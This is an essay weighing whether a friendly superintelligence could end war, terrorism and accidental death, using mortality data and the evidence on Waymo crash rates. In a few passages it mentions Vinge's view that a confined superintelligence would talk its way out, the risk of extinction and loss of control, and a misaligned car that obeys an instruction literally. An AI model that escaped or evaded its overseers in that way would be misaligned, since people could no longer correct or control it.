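# Could a friendly superintelligence end war, terrorism and accidental death within decades?

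## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a machine far more intelligent than any human, with goals that are good for people, could end war, terrorism and fatal accidents within a few decades. The idea grew out of speculation in the 1960s about machines that design better machines. Most of the people who developed it also thought that such a machine could cause a disaster. People disagree about how likely the good outcome is and whether any amount of intelligence would be enough to achieve it.

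### The vocabulary

The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit formerly called the Singularity Institute, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Social skills matter for the question of war. By definition, a superintelligence would negotiate better than any living diplomat, but this doesn't guarantee that two hostile governments would sign an agreement it drafted.

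An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability grows faster and faster. It starts when engineers build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI. That machine then designs an even better designer, and so on. The loop may not keep accelerating. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) explains that each improvement makes further ones easier to find, but the easiest improvements are made first, which leaves the harder ones.

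Suppose, as a toy model, that each round of redesign makes possible a further gain *r* times the size of the last. If *r* stays above 1, the gains grow without limit, but if *r* is 0.5, they never total more than twice the first one. The 2010 paper argued that a fast explosion was more likely, partly because there might by then be a surplus of hardware on which to run many copies of the new system.

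The singularity is the period of very rapid change that believers in an intelligence explosion expect it to bring.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, lead author of that 2010 paper, uses "Friendly AI" to mean an advanced AI whose goals reliably benefit people. Making them reliable is the hard part, because the goals have to survive the system's rewriting of its own code. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate how they might with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. By the same reasoning, a system with benevolent goals would avoid edits that destroy those goals, provided it can predict what the edits will do.

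Alignment is a weaker condition than friendliness. An aligned AI pursues what its designers or users intend, while a misaligned one can follow an instruction literally and miss its intent. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a self-driving car asked to reach the airport as fast as possible. The passenger arrives covered in vomit and pursued by helicopters. But even a perfectly aligned AI could leave the world no safer, because an army could use it to plan effective invasions.

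### Where the claim comes from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the assertion that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything else. According to Roanoke College, which reproduces the line from a later book, he also expected "useful political and economic suggestions" from the machine, a more modest claim than world peace.

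Good attached a condition: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". MIRI, oddly, ends its quotation of the passage just before those words. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, kept them, and thought Good had failed to pursue the disturbing part. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University, and he wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. (Good had thought it more probable than not within the twentieth century, and was wrong. Vinge's window is still open.)

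Vinge did not expect superintelligence to be a willing servant a thousand times as capable as its owner, or the universe to be full of "benevolent gods", though his essay describes that dream. He thought physical confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would eventually talk its way out. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, and that competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He considered human extinction a possible result.

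Vinge defines the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded", which raises a further difficulty for optimists. If nobody can model the world after that point, nobody can forecast that it will have no wars. Anyone who confidently promises peace after the singularity therefore needs a weaker definition of it than Vinge's.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length work for the Singularity Institute, expresses the hope in its strongest form. One of Yudkowsky's stock summaries of what "friendly" means includes "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". That would include almost all deaths in war, terrorist attacks and accidents, since hardly any of the victims consent. The word "involuntary" reflects his suggestion that death may be wrong only insofar as somebody does not want to die.

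Yudkowsky also sketched a mechanism, the Sysop Scenario. A friendly superintelligence would become the operating system for all the matter in human space, making it as impossible to kill or harm someone without permission as to break a law of physics. People could otherwise do as they liked. Yudkowsky called the scenario a side issue, an extreme case that shows why the goals have to be right. It still illustrates what it might take to literally eliminate war, terrorism and accidental death.

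The Singularity Institute's later case was more guarded. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI smarter than humans could help eradicate diseases and avert long-term nuclear risks, but admitted in the same paper that they couldn't have much confidence in human-level AI arriving within the next few decades. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously, "if we can achieve it". MIRI included world peace among the things a superintelligence might achieve if its programmers gave it the right motivations.

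Probably the most widely known version of the claim comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit under the physicist Max Tegmark, which says a superintelligence "might help us eradicate war, disease, and poverty" by inventing revolutionary technologies. That sentence gives no date and doesn't mention terrorism or accidents. The institute adds that some experts fear the creation of strong AI might be the last event in human history as well as the biggest, unless people first learn to align the machine's goals with their own. At the time, the institute held that the way to win the race between technology and wisdom was to speed up wisdom without impeding technology. Its emphasis has since shifted, and its *Our Position on AI* lists nuclear escalation, extreme concentration of power and loss of control among the dangers and calls regulation critical. Others still express hope, including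 Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and lists "peace and governance" among the five areas where he is most excited about powerful AI.

The full claim therefore combines Yudkowsky's idea of elimination, a timetable like Vinge's, and the institutes' explicit mention of war.

### How much is being claimed

The claim that AI could end war, terrorism and accidental death can be made in weaker or stronger forms. The weakest is that AI could help reduce deaths from these causes, which doesn't require superintelligence. For accidents, a braking system that saves some drivers is enough to make this true, even if every other use of AI falls short.

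A stronger claim is that AI could sharply reduce deaths from war, terrorism and accidents, such as by half or by nine tenths. This would require capable systems to be in wide use. The claim could be true even if, for instance, poor countries waited years for the benefits and a few wars continued.

The strongest claim is that within decades, deaths from war, terrorism and accidents will each fall worldwide to zero or to isolated cases, and stay there. A single government that refuses to disarm, or a single region that never gets the safer machines, can leave too many deaths to count as isolated. The claim would also fail if peace lasted forty years and then collapsed.

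People often use arguments for the weak claim to support the strong one. The Future of Life Institute's phrase makes this easy to do, because it combines the cautious words "might" and "help" with the much stronger "eradicate". A record of fewer road deaths is good evidence that AI saves lives, but very little evidence about whether it could end the last civil war.

### The chain of premises

For the strongest version to come true in the way its supporters hope, six things have to hold.

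1. Superintelligence arrives soon, early enough to leave time for its effects within the promised decades.
2. It is controllable or friendly. Either people can direct and correct it, or its own goals reliably benefit them.
3. Intelligence is enough to remove the causes of these deaths.
4. The benefits reach everyone, including people in poor, isolated or hostile states.
5. People accept the means, whatever those turn out to be: monitoring, restrictions on weapons, limits on driving.
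6. The transition itself causes no catastrophe, such as a war over who builds the machine first.

Premise 3 gets the least defence in this early literature. MIRI argues that intelligence produces power, including the power of guns and money, which clever people invented. A superintelligence could break into computer networks, take over machines, run experiments and manipulate people, all faster than humans could respond. This is a reasonable case that such a system would be powerful, but a much weaker case that it could remove the causes of war, because MIRI's own illustration of human intelligence includes the capacity to wipe ourselves out with nuclear weapons.

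Yudkowsky imagines a planet where the choice of which side of the road to drive on is a violently political issue. Both factions want fewer crashes and disagree only about which side is safer. A friendly traffic controller can settle the dispute by finding out which side produces fewer accidents and sending the cars there. More intelligence helps because the dispute is about a fact. Yudkowsky concedes that he can't think of any interesting real issue that people have argued entirely in such terms. If two groups want the same hill, or each wants to rule the other, a better answer to a factual question may not resolve their conflict.

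So premise 3 may be true of road crashes but false of wars. It needs a separate assessment for war, terrorism and accidents, and the full claim holds only if the premise is true of all three.

Deaths from war could fall to zero without premise 2 or premise 5, for example if humans went extinct or a machine imposed peace on people who hated the terms. Both premises are there because the claim is about an outcome worth having. Dropping them would make the claim easier to satisfy, but only by counting outcomes that few people would want.

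### What the chain does to the odds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true. Most people would call each one likely. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about one in four. For the conclusion to reach even odds, each premise needs a probability of about 89%. For 90% confidence in the conclusion, each needs about 98%.

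Premises are independent if learning that one is true would not change the odds on the others. The premises here are plainly not independent. In general, the chance that all the premises are true is the chance of premise 1, times the chance of premise 2 given premise 1, times the chance of premise 3 given both, and so on. With six premises at 80% each and no information about how they are connected, that chance can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the premises are always either all true or all false, and zero if at least one premise is false in every possible case.

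Some of the connections between the premises make the claim more likely. A friendly superintelligence would, more or less by definition, aim to spread its benefits widely and to use means that people can accept. Once it existed, it could also steer the rest of the transition, as Yudkowsky proposed for what he called a Transition Guide. If the first three premises stay at 80% each, but the last three rise to 95% each once the first three hold, the chance that all six hold is about 44%.

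Other connections make the claim less likely to hold. An early arrival leaves less time for safety work, and Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that AI might reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safeguards. Rapid progress also makes the transition harder to manage. The abstract of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible century of technological progress within a few years, with new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the problems to handle in rapid succession. A friendly superintelligence also could not prevent a war that began before it was built.

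For example, we could lower the chance of control or friendliness, given an early arrival, from 80% to 75%, which is as low as it can go while both premises keep their overall 80%. If we also lower the chance of a safe transition, given everything else, to 60%, the product drops to about 18%.

Critics can abuse this sort of arithmetic. They can split any forecast into ten steps, give each an 80% chance, and get an overall probability of 11%. The remedy is to estimate each step's probability assuming all the earlier steps have come true, and to be willing to answer 99% when that is the best estimate.

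However the premises are connected, the full claim cannot be more probable than its least probable premise. Someone who gives friendliness or control a 30% chance can give the full claim at most 30%, even if meeting that premise would make all the later ones certain. Friendliness helps least with premise 3, because good intentions do not give a system a way to settle a particular war.

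## How many people die from war, terrorism and accidents, and what would elimination mean?

Accidents kill about thirteen times as many people each year as armed conflict and more than five hundred times as many as terrorism. Ending war and terrorism alone would prevent only about 7% of the deaths from all three causes.

### The yearly toll

Most of the accident figures come from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Injuries and violence* (2024) attributes 4.4 million deaths a year, nearly 8% of all deaths, to injuries of every kind, including 3.16 million to unintentional injuries. These totals date from 2019. The road figure comes from WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), and the worldwide figure for falls comes from *Injury Burden in India, 1990 to 2023*. The drowning row uses WHO's 2024 report on drowning, and the burns and poisoning rows use other WHO material.

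The standard source for armed conflict is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project whose latest results appear in Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). The terrorism figure is from the *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), a yearly report by the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank in Sydney. The murder rate, 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, is from a United Nations text quoted on the website Human Progress. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that is roughly 420,000 murders.

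| Cause | Deaths in a year | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, all types | 3.16 million | 2019 | WHO |
| – road crashes | 1.19 million | 2021 | WHO |
| – falls | 684,000 | 2019 | *Injury Burden in India, 1990 to 2023* |
| – drowning | 300,000 | 2021 | WHO |
| – fire and burns | 180,000 | typical year | WHO |
| – poisoning | 84,000 | 2019 | WHO |
| – other accidents | roughly 700,000 | mixed | subtraction |
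| Murder | roughly 420,000 | 2024 | Human Progress, with arithmetic |
| Armed conflict | 244,600 | 2025 | Uppsala University |
| Terrorism | 5,582 | 2025 | Institute for Economics and Peace |

"Other accidents" include choking, machinery, snakebite and natural disasters. The Global Burden of Disease study's separate estimates are fairly close to WHO's. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) puts deaths from unintentional injuries, excluding transport, at 2.08 million. WHO's total excluding road deaths is just under 2 million.

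At these rates, accidents kill as many people in four weeks as armed conflict killed in all of 2025, and as many in about fifteen hours as terrorism killed that year. But disease and old age kill far more people than accidents. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes. War, terrorism and accidents together account for 5% to 6% of these.

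Ending war and terrorism would not end murder, which kills about 1.7 people for each one who dies in armed conflict. Homicide killed more people in 2021 than armed conflict and terrorism combined, according to *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Weiss (2023), in *Homicide Is a Bigger Killer Than Armed Conflict and Terrorism Combined*, gives UNODC's total for that year as about 458,000. The gap has since narrowed because conflict deaths have risen and the murder rate has fallen. The Future of Life Institute's phrase about eradicating war doesn't mention murder, though Yudkowsky's "involuntary death" would include it. Neither phrase obviously includes suicide, which accounts for about one in six injury deaths (WHO, 2022).

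### How the counts overlap

Some deaths belong in more than one row of the table. According to the German broadcaster DW, UCDP's total covers conflicts involving at least one state, conflicts between non-state groups, and "one-sided" violence against civilians. In 2025, one-sided violence killed about 76,500 people and non-state conflicts about 14,500, which leaves roughly 153,600 deaths from conflicts involving a state. UCDP calls a conflict a "war" when it causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year.

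UCDP counts only deaths directly caused by violence. It leaves out people who die of hunger or disease because a war has destroyed their farms and hospitals, so its figures understate how many lives peace would save. Even the number of direct deaths is uncertain. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses UCDP data but reports more than 255,000 deaths for 2025, about 4% above UCDP's own figure.

UCDP counts fights between Mexican drug cartels as non-state conflicts, and UNODC counts killings by organised criminal groups as a category of homicide, so the same victim can appear in both totals.

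Terrorism overlaps with the other rows even more. The index relies on TerrorismTracker, a commercial database of attacks reported in open sources since 2007. The deadliest attack it lists for 2025 killed 120 soldiers at a military position in Burkina Faso, and JNIM, a jihadist group at war with the government, claimed responsibility. Under UCDP's definitions, that attack was a battle. UNODC classes terrorist killings as homicide. The definition in its *Intentional Homicide* (2026) covers attacks that aim to intimidate a population or compel a government, where the targets are civilians or others taking no active part in hostilities. A villager murdered by Islamic State could therefore count as a victim of armed conflict, terrorism and homicide.

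Ending war might end most terrorism too. The Institute for Economics and Peace found that only 1% of terrorism deaths in 2025, or about 56 people, occurred outside conflict-affected countries. Vision of Humanity's *Countries most impacted by terrorism in 2026*, from the same institute, reports that 93% occurred in countries experiencing conflict, which would leave about 390 deaths elsewhere. The figures may differ because the institute used two different lists of countries. Using either one to estimate how many deaths would remain without war assumes that attacks stop when the wider war does, but an armed group can reject a peace that everyone else has signed.

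The murder figures rely heavily on estimates. If a country has reported one homicide rate since 2000, UNODC uses it for every year. If a country has reported two to eight, UNODC draws straight lines between them and uses the first and last values for the years before and after. It gives most countries with no data their region's average. These methods are sensible for estimating a world total, but they would be poor at detecting the end of murder, because UNODC would go on estimating murders in a country that had stopped reporting even if the killings there had stopped.

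### How low is low enough?

Elimination allows only isolated cases, so even a 99% cut would fall short. Accidents would still kill about 32,000 people a year, more than five times as many as terrorism kills now. A 99% cut in conflict deaths would leave about 2,400 a year, enough for two wars by UCDP's definition.

### Trends, and the fastest falls on record

The murder rate is falling slowly. It was 6.9 per 100,000 people in 2000 and 5.8 in 2021, according to UNODC figures reported by Professional Security, a British trade magazine. According to the text that Human Progress quotes, the rate fell by 14% between 2015 and 2024 and will reach 4.5 by 2030 if the trend continues. At that pace the rate halves about every 43 years, which makes a sharp reduction within decades plausible, but not elimination.

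Deaths from terrorism have nearly halved in a decade. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) records a peak of 10,882 in 2015 and a low of 5,582 in 2025, with falls since 2007 of 99% in Iraq and 95% in Afghanistan. Iraq's fall shows that a country can nearly eliminate terrorism deaths even from a very high level. Afghanistan's fall is harder to interpret because the Taliban changed from a terror group to a state actor. Vision of Humanity's *What is the Global Terrorism Index?* attributes a 9% fall in worldwide deaths, reported in the 2023 edition, to that change.

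The death count can also fall while an insurgency grows stronger. In Burkina Faso, terrorists killed 996 civilians in 2024 and 157 in 2025, while deaths among soldiers and police rose from 419 to 643. The Institute for Economics and Peace thinks jihadists in the region are sparing civilians to win support and consolidate the territory they have taken.

Armed conflict is getting worse. UCDP recorded 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, and 13 of them were wars. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that total deaths rose from 187,000 in 2024 to 244,600 in 2025.

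Trends in accidents vary by type. *Global, regional, national burden and trends of unintentional injuries* finds that the age-adjusted rate of these injuries fell between 1990 and 2021, and projects further declines to 2035. The United Nations wants to halve road deaths by 2030, but *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023* concludes that investment and policy fall short of what this would require.

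Deaths from one type of accident can fall while deaths from others rise, as happened in Canada. *Temporal trends in leading causes of injury deaths in Canada* reports that deaths from land transport fell from 9.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 people between 2000 and 2023. Over the same period, deaths from falls rose from 5.1 to 20.1 per 100,000, and deaths from poisoning rose from 3.1 to 18.7. These rates are not adjusted for age, so an ageing population pushes up the figure for falls. Drug overdoses drive the figure for poisoning.

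Airlines have the best safety record in transport, and are perhaps the closest any large accident category has come to eliminating deaths. Barnett and Reig Torra, in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years. This improvement took half a century in a tightly regulated industry with professional operators, and crashes still happen. One in Ahmedabad in June 2025 killed 241 people on board.

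Roads have improved more slowly, even in the best-performing countries. Sweden's road deaths fell from about 1,300 in 1970 to about 230 in 2023, even though its population grew. Its rate is now around 2.2 per 100,000, compared with about 15 for the world. If every country matched Sweden, road deaths would drop by about 85%, to roughly 180,000 a year, which is still well short of elimination. Most of that reduction would have to happen in low- and middle-income countries, where 92% of road deaths occur, according to WHO.

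### Why a quiet decade does not show that war has ended

Accident and murder totals change slowly because each is the sum of a huge number of small events. A few wars account for most war deaths, so a single war can double the world total. In 2025, the war between Russia and Ukraine, one of 65 conflicts, caused about 62% of all battle-related deaths. One-sided killing reached its highest level since 1994, mainly because of massacres after the fall of the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

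Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted one to the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). Among the larger wars, the chance that a war kills at least *x* soldiers falls roughly in proportion to

*x*^(−0.53).

By this formula, wars that are at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step before. The two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in the data set. An average taken over a calm period will nearly always be too low, because it leaves out the rare wars that cause most of the deaths.

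Suppose, as a toy model, that wars on the scale of the Second World War start at random, once a century on average, and that this rate never changes. The chance of a decade without one is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, and the chance of eighty years without one is about 45%. The peace would have to last about 300 years before the chance of it happening by luck fell to 5%.

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) makes the best-known case that violence has declined. He argues that states, trade, literacy and changing moral attitudes have made people less violent over the centuries. Murder rates in western Europe are a small fraction of what they were in the Middle Ages, and the great powers have avoided fighting each other directly since the 1950s. Pinker measures violence mainly as a person's risk of dying from it, so a war of a given size counts for less in a more populous world.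 He discusses the heavy tail of war sizes and doesn't claim that another huge war is impossible.

Cirillo and Taleb replied in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), which covers two thousand years of war. They found that the true average size of large wars is considerably higher than the recorded average, and that the gaps between such wars show no clear trend. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), objected to dividing deaths by world population, because most of the people added by population growth had no part in the wars. He found no general decline over two centuries in how often states use force when they have the opportunity, or in how deadly their wars become, though states did use force less often after the Cold War.

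Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would need to continue for at least another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from luck. When he simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, neither periods as calm as the decades after 1945 nor periods as bloody as the decades before were unusual. His estimate is shorter than the 300 years in the toy model because he tracked the deadliest quarter of interstate wars, which are more frequent than world wars and so provide evidence faster.

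The risk of large wars may still have fallen. Such wars are so rare that a real drop in the risk could look like luck for a century, and Clauset says his result does not detract from the proposed explanations of the peace. Pinker's case is much stronger for murder than for war, because hundreds of thousands of murders a year make a trend visible. The jump in conflicts since 2023 is also too recent to show that the risk of a great war has permanently risen.

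So if someone promises to end war within thirty years, a count of wars could not confirm success by that deadline, though other evidence might. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, less than three years after the last natural case, because doctors understood how it spread and had searched for remaining outbreaks. For war, the equivalent would be evidence that its causes had gone or that nobody could start one any more, which is much harder to check than the absence of a virus.

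### Where the 1,400-year life comes from

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom suggests that people might live about 1,400 years on average if superintelligence led to medicine that reversed ageing. He uses the figure to argue about how much risk from AI is worth accepting, but it is also relevant to accidents and violence because it depends on assumptions about death.

In developed countries, Bostrom writes, healthy people aged 20 to 25 die at a rate of about 0.05% to 0.08% a year. He supposes that everyone keeps that rate for good. When the yearly risk of death *m* never changes, the expected remaining lifespan is 1/*m*, just as someone who throws a die until a six comes up needs six throws on average. With a risk of 0.07%,

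1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,430 years,

which he rounds to 1,400. The ends of his range give 2,000 and 1,250 years. These are averages, and half of the people would be dead after about 990 years.

The calculation still includes deaths from accidents and murder. Bostrom notes that most deaths at this age have external causes, and calls the estimate conservative partly because superintelligence could also reduce accidents.

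Mortality statistics show how much difference that would make. The US National Center for Health Statistics, in *Deaths: Leading Causes for 2019*, gives a death rate of 69.7 per 100,000 for ages 15 to 24, almost exactly Bostrom's 0.07%. Accidents made up 39.5% of those deaths, suicide 20% and homicide 16%. Accidents and homicide therefore account for about 55% of the remaining risk, or 38.7 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Eliminating some or all of these deaths would give the following lifespans.

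| What superintelligence removes, besides ageing | Remaining yearly deaths per 100,000 | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 69.7 | about 1,430 |
| 90% of accidents | 44.9 | about 2,230 |
| 90% of accidents and homicides | 34.9 | about 2,870 |
| All accidents and homicides | 31.0 | about 3,230 |
| All accidents, homicides and suicides | 17.1 | about 5,850 |

Ending war and terrorism alone would barely change the first row, because so few young Americans die of either. The United States has an unusually high murder rate for a rich country, so the gain from ending homicide would be smaller in other rich countries. All these lifespans are based on illness staying as rare as it is at age 20.

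They also leave out any catastrophe that didn't happen in the year the statistics cover. A war that killed 1% of humanity once a century would add an average of 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If accidents and murders continued at today's rates, such wars would shorten the expected lifespan from about 1,430 years to about 1,250. If both had been eliminated, the wars would shorten it from about 3,230 years to about 2,440.

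## Which accidental deaths could AI prevent?

The longest of those lifespans require preventing at least 90% of accidental deaths. More than a third of these deaths happen on roads, where there is good evidence that AI can prevent most serious crashes in the places where companies have tried it. There is much less evidence on falls, drowning and the other causes, and a good deal of it is negative.

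William Haddon, a doctor who ran the first US highway safety agency, divided accidents into three stages when someone can step in: before, during and after the event. Automatic brakes act before a crash, airbags during it and ambulances after it. Today's AI is mostly good at noticing hazards. That ability is enough when the AI also controls the brakes, but much less useful when somebody still has to catch a falling person.

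### Road crashes

Drink, speed and inattention contribute to a large share of fatal crashes, and a car driven by software has no driver to be drunk or distracted. Automatic emergency braking already takes over from drivers in the last second or two before a collision, and driverless taxis do all the driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the driverless taxi operator with the most evidence behind it.

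The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with no one in the driver's seat, up to January 2025. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts for the same places, kinds of road and types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, that set off an airbag, or that were suspected of causing serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of airbag crashes was 91% lower (76% to 98%). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher than the benchmark for any of the eleven crash types.

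Waymo has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The second figure compares about three Waymo crashes with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exact.

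The best outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US motor insurers fund. Driverless operators had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even crashes that injure someone. To allow for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

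The IIHS study and Waymo's own figures both put Waymo well ahead of human drivers, but they use very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark driver has 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark driver has 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. The IIHS study, by Teoh and colleagues, used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and left out Waymo's more trivial crashes. Both approaches are defensible, so the exact percentage deserves little trust.

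### Whether the figures show fewer deaths

The IIHS data cover too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. On the roads that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the human crash rate would have about a one-in-three chance of the same result, since e^(−1.1) is about 0.33.

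At the same human rate, we would expect about six deaths over 271 million miles. At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by a car that drove off, as *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes. Neither death looks like the Waymo's fault, but both count here because the human rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. If the true average were six deaths, there would be two or fewer about 6% of the time. This is suggestive evidence that Waymos are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, but the human data is older and comes from a slightly different set of cities.

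*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) works out how far a company would have to drive to be sure. If deaths occur at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in R miles is e^(−λR). This drops to 5% when

R = 3.0 / λ.

The paper starts from a rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers and sets the standard at half that rate. Proving that a system meets it takes about 422 million miles without a death, which the paper doubles to 844 million as a safety margin. After two deaths, the proof would take nearly 890 million miles even without the margin. Waymo could drive that far within a few years if it keeps growing.

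### What the critics say

The human average includes drunk drivers, people texting and old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that beating that average mainly shows the value of automatic braking. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, offer some evidence against this. They used insurance claims to compare Waymo with recent human-driven cars, which usually have automatic braking, and Waymo still had about 90% fewer injury claims. Independent researchers haven't repeated that comparison, and every crash rate in this literature is calculated from mileage that Waymo reports itself.

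According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of totals can work as publicity and play down unusual failures. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls the human standard "way too low" in its title. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting a terrible human record. The average driver seems the right comparison for estimating lives saved, because the taxis would replace average drivers. It's the wrong comparison for judging whether deaths could be eliminated, because that depends on how many remain.

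A bigger problem is the narrow range of places covered. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% for human drivers. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside to be hurt, a real benefit that extra taxi traffic could cancel. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. The study also had too few crashes involving cyclists to draw a conclusion about their safety. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president restricts the conclusion to safety "on a limited scale".

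The results may not carry over to other companies either. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Most operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which can't show how often driverless cars crash.

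Even if road deaths fell by 95% worldwide, which is a generous assumption, about 60,000 people a year would still die. Most road deaths happen in places unlike Phoenix. According to WHO, more than half of the victims are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. A driverless car can avoid hitting them, but it can't help a motorcyclist who skids on gravel.

### Falls

Most people who die from falls are old. Many break a hip and die weeks later from complications. AI is usually used to detect falls through a watch, camera or radar sensor and call for help. This helps people who would otherwise lie on the floor all night, but it doesn't prevent the broken hip.

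Detecting falls is also harder in real life than in a laboratory, where young volunteers fall onto mats. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà et al., 2012) tested thirteen detection methods on recordings of 29 real falls. On average, the methods caught 57% of the falls, and a day's monitoring produced between 3 and 85 false alarms. Newer systems are probably better, but the gap between staged and real falls is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure based only on staged ones.

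Shorr and colleagues (2012) studied bed alarms, which sound when a patient starts to get up, in a trial with 27,672 hospital patients. They taught and encouraged nurses on some wards to use the alarms. Use rose greatly, but falls did not decrease (risk ratio 1.09, interval 0.85 to 1.53). A fall takes only a second or two, and a nurse who hears the alarm still has to cross the ward. A better algorithm might give earlier warning, but someone would still have to reach the patient in time.

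Cushioning falls hasn't worked well either. Mackey and colleagues (2019) laid shock-absorbing floors in some rooms of a Canadian care home and ordinary floors in others, and after four years found no reduction in serious injuries.

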